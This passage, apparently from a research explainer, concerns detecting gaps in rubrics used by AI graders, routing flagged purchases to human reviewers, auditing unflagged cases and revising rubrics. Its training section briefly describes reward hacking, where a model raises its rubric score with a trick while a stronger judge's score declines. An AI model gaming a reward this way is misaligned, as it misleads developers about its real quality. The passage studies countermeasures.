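The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to its internal parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving the missing weight therefore halves the largest possible error. The result assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, so it would not apply to a purchasing manager who rejects any option that involves loss of control, whatever its other merits.

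### Whether rubric-free judgments are too unreliable

In the table above, the rubric-free score was a worse reward than human-written rubrics on all three tests, and the same was true of the paper's six other measures. This supports the objection that taking the rubric away could bring back the problems it was meant to solve. Chen and colleagues explain that developers adopted rubrics because overall scores don't show the reasons behind them and because graders respond to superficial cues.

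*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how much consistency graders lose without a rubric. Two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. With the full scoring standard, differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained only 0.2 percent.

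Lin then removed parts of the standard for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, so 1 means the graders are interchangeable.

| What the graders received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without either, the graders also gave higher scores, by 7.4 percent of full marks. They still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between scores shrank to about a third of their former size.

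So the official answer kept these graders consistent, and removing only the criteria made no measurable difference. But a purchase has no official answer, so a grader judging the carton contract without a rubric would be in the same position as Lin's graders in the last row. The company should expect it to be inconsistent and somewhat lenient. Leniency is the more serious problem here, because a lenient grader will approve contracts it should have questioned.

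Lin measured whether graders agreed with one another, but no human examiner marked the answers. If every grader gave the carton contract six out of six, they would be perfectly consistent even if that score were wrong.

The objection is convincing if the company plans to replace the rubric score with an overall verdict, but much weaker if the verdict is only used to flag cases for a person to review. The rubric score then stands unless that person decides otherwise, and a mistaken flag takes a few minutes to check.

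Suppose 10 of 1,000 purchases fall into a coverage gap and the other 990 are sound. A grader working without the rubric objects to 6 of the 10 and to 8 percent of the sound purchases, or about 79. Rejecting every purchase the grader objects to would block those 79 sound purchases and still let 4 bad ones through. Staff could instead review the roughly 85 objections, 6 of which would reveal a gap that the rubric would have missed.

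Repeating the judgment can reduce the random part of the inconsistency. If the company runs the grader three times and flags a purchase only when the grader objects in at least two of them, the false alarm rate falls from 8 to 1.8 percent, or about 18 purchases, and the chance of catching a gap rises from 60 to 65 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent across runs, so the real benefit would be smaller.

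### The carton contract without the checklist

To try this on the carton contract, the company gives a grader the purchase request, the four offers and the signed contract, but not the rubric's six items. It then asks the grader whether the company should have signed, and why.

Suppose the grader says no and gives two reasons: the price is a little higher than last year's, and the supplier's agent can change the terms without approval. The first reason falls under the rubric's price items, which the agent being graded met by comparing the offers. The second matches no item. The purchasing staff now have the exact clause and a candidate for a seventh item, which they would still have to approve and test.

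Filters meant to prevent false alarms could discard that second reason. The reviewer instructions in Tkachenko and colleagues warn against raising scenarios that the user didn't describe, and suggest asking whether the answer would still be correct without the flagged point. A reviewer could reasonably discard the reason on those grounds, because the contract supplies the cartons the company asked for. The reviewer could also reasonably keep it, because the same instructions count legal and financial risks as valid concerns. For purchases, the company should explicitly ask what the contract commits it to.

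The grader may also miss the clause, which is 40 words in a 4,000-word order form, or read it as ordinary flexibility. If so, it approves the contract, the two judgments agree, and the contract isn't flagged. Taking away the rubric removes one cause of shared error, but graders can still share blind spots from their training.

The company could improve its chances by showing the grader the contract beside a fixed-terms offer and asking for differences that the six items don't cover.

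Negative probing could work even before the first such contract arrives, because it requires no past examples. The staff would ask a model to describe the worst purchase that could still score six out of six. A capable model might well suggest a contract whose terms the supplier can rewrite, as well as a purchase from a supplier under sanctions or a subscription that nobody can cancel. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the technique only on answers to questions, so its value for purchasing rubrics is unknown.

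## Sending cases to human reviewers and measuring what is missed

A flag has no effect until someone reads the case. Reviewers' time costs money, so a company needs a rule for deciding which cases to send them. It also needs a way to find the gaps that no signal flagged.

### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule comes from C.-K. Chow. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper, and Chow gave a general treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the probability that an automatic verdict is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong verdict, and *c* the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict costs *pL* on average, so a review is worthwhile if

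$$pL > c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a review takes $10 of a purchasing manager's time and a wrongly approved purchase costs the company $2,000 on average. The manager should review any purchase with more than a 0.5 percent chance of a wrong verdict. If the company could lose only $40 on an order of tape, the cutoff for that order is 25 percent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost of declining to answer vary from case to case.

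The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only 80 percent of the wrong verdicts they see, a review prevents less harm, and the cutoff for the $2,000 purchase rises from 0.5 to 0.625 percent.

The rule also needs an accurate *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cutoff for each class. A company could similarly demand more confidence before approving a purchase than before refusing one.

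For a familiar kind of purchase, the company can estimate *p* from past reviews. If the manager overturned 8 of the last 400 verdicts, *p* is about 2 percent. A new kind of purchase has no past reviews, and a model's own probability is a guess because the model learned from different kinds of cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining to judge such cases novelty rejection. It distinguishes this from ambiguity rejection, which applies where a model can't learn the right answer, for example because its input lacks a relevant feature.

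A missing criterion is a missing feature of this kind. If the company estimates *p* from the verdicts on the six items, the carton contract gets the same *p* as any other contract with a perfect score, perhaps 0.3 percent, and the company, following Chow's rule, approves it without review.

### Ten thousand purchases

Suppose the company grades 10,000 purchases in a year and 100 of them fall into coverage gaps. Its detector flags 70 percent of those 100 purchases and 5 percent of the rest.

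| | Coverage gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About one flagged purchase in eight is a real gap, compared with one in 315 of the rest. If every gap is a wrong approval that costs $2,000, reviewing the flagged purchases costs $5,650 and can save $140,000. Reviewing the rest would cost $94,350 and save only $60,000, so under Chow's rule they should not be reviewed. If each gap cost $5,000, reviewing the rest would save more than it cost.

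Pan and colleagues measured a real review queue, although for conflicting criteria rather than missing ones. On the HUMAINE comparisons, a rule that weighted the criteria equally picked 26,710 winners, 487 of which were errors because the person had chosen the other answer. The researchers queued the 2,222 verdicts (8.3 percent) that didn't hold across a range of reasonable weightings. The queue caught 263 of the errors (54 percent), and about one queued verdict in eight was wrong, much as in the invented example. A statistical model trained to predict errors could have caught 76 percent of them, but only by queuing 20 percent of the verdicts.

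Pan and colleagues point out that putting an error in a queue doesn't correct it. If the company's reviewers recognize 80 percent of the gaps they see, they will catch 56 of the 70, and 44 of the 100 will get through. Reviewers may also become careless when seven flags in eight are false alarms. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research and law on grading legal exams, describes how testing organizations hide scripts with known scores among the others to detect changes in their graders. The company could hide known gaps in its queue too.

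### Checking the purchases that nobody flagged

The company doesn't know the numbers in the "not flagged" row of the table. It knows only that reviewers confirmed 70 gaps among 565 flagged purchases, and that count would be the same whether the detector had missed no gaps or thousands. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the selected cases alone can't put any useful limit on what a search missed, so somebody has to check a sample of the cases it left out.

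When one side in a lawsuit searches its files for documents to hand over, courts sometimes require it to review a sample of the documents the search did not match. A decision on FindLaw describes a January 2023 order that required the company Deal Genius to do this after it had used search terms.

Suppose the purchasing staff check 500 unflagged purchases at random. They should expect to find 500 × 30 / 9,435, or about 1.6 gaps, and they have a 20 percent chance of finding none. If they find none, they can calculate how many gaps the detector might still have missed. With *N* unflagged purchases, *M* missed gaps and a sample of *n*, the probability of a clean sample is

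$$P(\text{none found}) = \binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For *N* = 9,435 and *n* = 500, this stays above 5 percent until *M* reaches 55. So a clean sample is compatible with as many as 54 missed gaps, in which case the detector would have caught only 70 of 124, or 56 percent. To rule out ten or more missed gaps with 95 percent confidence, the staff would need a clean sample of about 2,440.

No cleverer sampling method can do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of checks must grow roughly in proportion to *N*/*M*, even if the method chooses each case in light of the previous ones and knows the right answer for every flagged case. Measuring the detection rate precisely takes even more work. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an example requiring a random sample with about 385 relevant documents, which means reading about 38,500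 documents if 1 percent are relevant. If gaps were equally common among our company's purchases, it would have to review every purchase for almost four years.

The staff also have to finalize the detector before they look at the sample. If they use the gaps they find to improve it, they need a new sample to test the improved version. They can test several detectors on one sample if they choose them all in advance, such as distance alone, distance plus the whole-case question, and both plus a rubric-free verdict. Each added signal may reduce the number of missed gaps and cannot increase it, but it makes the queue longer.

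Random checks are a poor way to catch gaps, since 500 of them cost $5,000 and would find one or two. They are still worth doing because they show whether the detector works and can uncover a kind of gap that none of the signals detects, such as the clause hidden in a regular supplier's order form.

### What a reviewer needs to see

If a flag comes without a reason, the reviewer has to search a 4,000-word contract for the problem. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies more informative abstentions in an AI assistant for online merchants. A coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialized model, which used to answer even when it shouldn't have. The researchers trained the smaller models to respond in those cases with a category and a written reason. The categories cover requests that are ambiguous, lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or belong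 to a different model. The coordinator can then ask the user a question or send the request elsewhere.

To label training examples, Xie and colleagues used four AI judges and kept an abstention only if all four chose the same category. On 1,202 requests that people had labeled, this consensus had a precision of 96.2 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single judge, but it cost 20 times as much. The researchers suggest requiring fewer judges to agree when the aim is to find cases for human review, where a missed case matters more than a false alarm.

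The share of requests handled correctly rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. A correct abstention counts as correct handling, so this result doesn't show how much the written reasons helped.

None of the four categories fits the carton contract, so the company would have to add one for a concern that no item covers. A reviewer could then receive something like this:

| Information | Carton contract |
|---|---|
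| The case | The purchase request, the four offers and the signed contract |
| The criterion verdicts | All six met, with the grader's reasons and the version of the rubric |
| The signal that fired | A grader without the rubric would have refused to sign. The distance from past purchases was normal. |
| The suspected missing concern | The supplier's agent can change prices, quantities and dates without approval. The clause is on page 9, and no item covers control over later terms. |

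What a reviewer needs to check depends on which signal flagged the case. A flag for distance alone, as with the grand piano, means only that the purchase is unusual. A rubric-free objection points to a specific clause, which the reviewer can read in a minute.

### A process for legal exams

Nagl proposes an exam grading process in which an AI judge drafts the grade. The judge must quote a passage for each point it awards, and a program checks that the passage appears in the answer. German law requires the examiner to read every script personally, so the examiner still makes the decision.

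The system flags some scripts no matter how confident the judge is. It does so when an answer takes an unforeseen path or contradicts itself, when the judge couldn't apply a criterion, when a quotation failed, or when the grade is near the pass mark. An unforeseen path is the exam's version of a coverage gap. The carton contract gets full marks it doesn't deserve because of such a gap, but in an exam the harm is usually the opposite, and a student with an original and defensible solution may lose marks because the rubric has no item for it.

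Exam rubrics can also have gaps like the one in the carton rubric. Nagl describes a Polish study of three AI-written judgments for a public-procurement exam. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Defining such errors in the rubric might have helped, but nobody tested that.

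The safeguards can require a lot of human work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70 percent of the items for the combined system to match human accuracy.

### Whether a rubric narrows the reviewer's view

A reviewer who starts from six items marked "met" may check those six verdicts for mistakes and never consider whether the rubric is missing an item. The evidence for this is indirect. Nagl reports on JudgmentBench, in which practicing attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. The attorneys' judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers with a rubric.

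The attorneys evidently could see differences that their rubric scores didn't reflect, but this doesn't prove that the rubrics made them overlook anything. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, whatever the criteria. The study also created its quality levels by prompting a model, which made all aspects of an answer better or worse together, and nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

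Other research in Nagl's review shows that graders tend to move their grades toward one they have already seen. Nagl therefore recommends that examiners form their own view before seeing the AI judge's grade. No one has yet tested whether they would then correct a wrong grade that the AI judge gave with confidence.

For purchases, the reviewer could read the request and the contract, write down "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then open the rubric verdicts and the suspected concern. This takes longer, but it gives the company a judgment that the rubric hasn't influenced. A reviewer who overlooks a 40-word clause at first may still catch it when the flag points to it.

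### From a ruling to a new version

If the manager agrees that the company should not have signed the carton contract, the first task is to cancel it or negotiate fixed terms. The manager then has to decide whether the rubric should change. Nagl's process records every human change to a grade as a correction to how a criterion was applied, a change to the rubric, or a reasoned decision about one case. Recording these separately prevents a grader's mistake from leading to an unnecessary new rule.

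If the company expects more contracts like this one and can state what is wrong with them, it should add a criterion that acts as a veto, since the contract would still pass if the new criterion only had equal weight. If such contracts are rare or need a lawyer's judgment, a narrower scope statement is better. The company could limit the rubric to purchases whose terms are final at signing and send all others to a person.

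A ruling may also have to include a method for calculating the total. In an example from Nagl, question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who defensibly answers no never reaches B. The examiner needs a separate rule for such answers, because scoring the student out of ten is unfair and scoring out of four gives full marks for less work.

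The revised rubric then gets a new version number, and every score should show the version that produced it. Nagl says examiners should regrade every earlier script on the changed criteria, because German law requires them to apply the same standard to all. Regrading also helps the company, because an AI grader can check all 10,000 purchases against the new item alone and may find the same clause in some of the 30 gaps that the detector missed.

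### The danger of writing a rule from one case

The staff could draw many different rules from a single contract. They might blame its length and prohibit contracts longer than six months, or require both sides to approve any change to the terms. Both rules would reject the carton contract, but they would give different results on similar purchases.

| Purchase | What the manager wants | Six-month limit | Both sides approve changes |
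|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, supplier can change the terms | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Twelve months at a fixed price | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| One month, supplier can change the terms | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Three months of heating oil at a published market price | Approve | Approve | Unclear |

The approval rule is clearly better, but the heating oil example shows that it still needs an exception or clearer wording. Nagl recommends testing AI judges in the same way, using variants of a real answer and deciding in advance how each change may affect the score.

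To measure the effect of more examples, Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics for spreadsheet tasks using either one attempt at each task or attempts by three AI models. Each method changed about 30 of 259 rubrics, but only nine rubrics were changed by both. Among rubrics repaired using three attempts, coverage of the benchmark's required fixes rose from 38.5 to 48.6 percent. Repairs based on one attempt did not improve coverage (39.1 percent before and 35.9 after).

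A repair based on several examples can still make a rubric worse. AI reviewers audited 19 of the rubrics that only the three-attempt method had repaired, and judged 11 of the repairs improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The researchers tested the repairs on the same attempts that had prompted them, so the repairs may work less well on new attempts.

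*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to prevent such errors through the prompt that asks a model to revise a rubric. The model receives the confirmed failure and all the revisions accepted so far. It must explain how the task justifies the change, and it may not add unsupported requirements or exclude other correct solutions.

### Flagged cases in a training run

In reinforcement learning, a flagged answer can change the model before anybody reviews it. Many training runs use GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the detector flags the first. The average is 0.75, so training would strongly reinforce the flagged answer.

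The simplest response is to leave the flagged answer out. The average of the other three is about 0.67, and only the answer with 0.8 is above it. If the flagged answer instead gets a reward of zero, the average falls to 0.5. The model then learns to avoid an answer that may be good, and training reinforces even the two answers with 0.6.

A person could instead score the flagged answer, but it would be safer for them to score all four, because a person's 0.7 may not mean the same as a rubric's 0.7. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rubric Dropout* that comparing answers to the same prompt is meaningless if each is graded on different criteria.

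The developers could also revise the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does this between stages, using the model's recent answers to find ambiguous criteria. It keeps a new wording only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a second check finds that the requirement hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often.

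On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, a small model scored 8.83 percent before training, 10.56 percent after ordinary GRPO and 13.02 percent with MetaRubric. Part of the gain came from stricter checks that an answer contains what it gets credit for. Freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights lowered the score by 3.17 points. But when Fan and Yoon trained a model from the start with the final rubric held fixed, it scored only 9.04 percent. A rubric adapted to the mistakes one model makes late in training may work poorly in a new run. Each result comes from a single training run.

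MetaRubric can't fill a coverage gap, because it preserves the original requirements. Someone would have to confirm the missing criterion, add it, and regrade any stored answers before using them again.

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric as written but ignore a random subset of its criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to raise its score with a trick that satisfies one criterion. In ordinary training on medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 percent with the full rubric and 30.1 percent with about half the criteria ignored. On science questions, the averages were 50.4 and 57.4 percent.

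When the system dropped about 60 percent of the medical criteria, the average fell to 27.7 percent, slightly worse than with no dropout. Yang and colleagues think too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Dropout can't help with a criterion that nobody wrote, because it is absent from every random selection.

### Deleting a criterion to test a detector

The 70 percent detection rate in the example was an assumption. A company could measure its detector's actual rate with the same deletion experiment that would test the whole-case question. It would remove a criterion from a sound rubric and count how often the detector flags the cases that depend on that criterion.

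Suppose the company has records of 60 purchases that it refused only because the agent had compared fewer than three offers. With the rubric item requiring three offers deleted, all 60 score 5 out of 5. If the detector flags 24 of them, it has caught 40 percent. The company should also run the detector on the same purchases with the full rubric. If it still flags 6 of the 60, something other than the deletion probably explains some of the 24 flags. Running the detector on a separate set of sound purchases gives the false alarm rate.

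The deletion has to remove every criterion that expresses the same requirement, because any that remains will still catch the case. When Yang and colleagues dropped criteria at random during training, the verdicts on a dropped criterion had an average correlation of 0.77 with those on the most similar remaining one. Dropping criteria with similar wording as a group reduced the correlation to about 0.40.

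The company should repeat the test with many criteria, since a detector may be good at detecting a missing price check but bad at detecting a missing safeguard. Some of the criteria should matter only for unusual purchases, because otherwise a distance check, which ignores the rubric, would look useless.

A search found no published test of this kind. The closest experiments differ in what they delete or what they measure. Aich and colleagues deleted criteria to test audits of whole rubrics, and Yang and colleagues dropped them to improve training. Fan and Yoon deleted required content from 1,000 answers and left the criteria unchanged. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the requirements that the answers no longer met, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8 percent. Their experiment measured grader error, but the same design would work for coverage gaps.

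Once the company has revised its rubric a few times, it can build more realistic tests from its own records. It can restore the version of the rubric from before the carton contract and check whether the detector flags the contracts that the new item rejects. For a fair result, it should use gaps found through complaints or random checks, since the detector has already caught the ones in its own queue.
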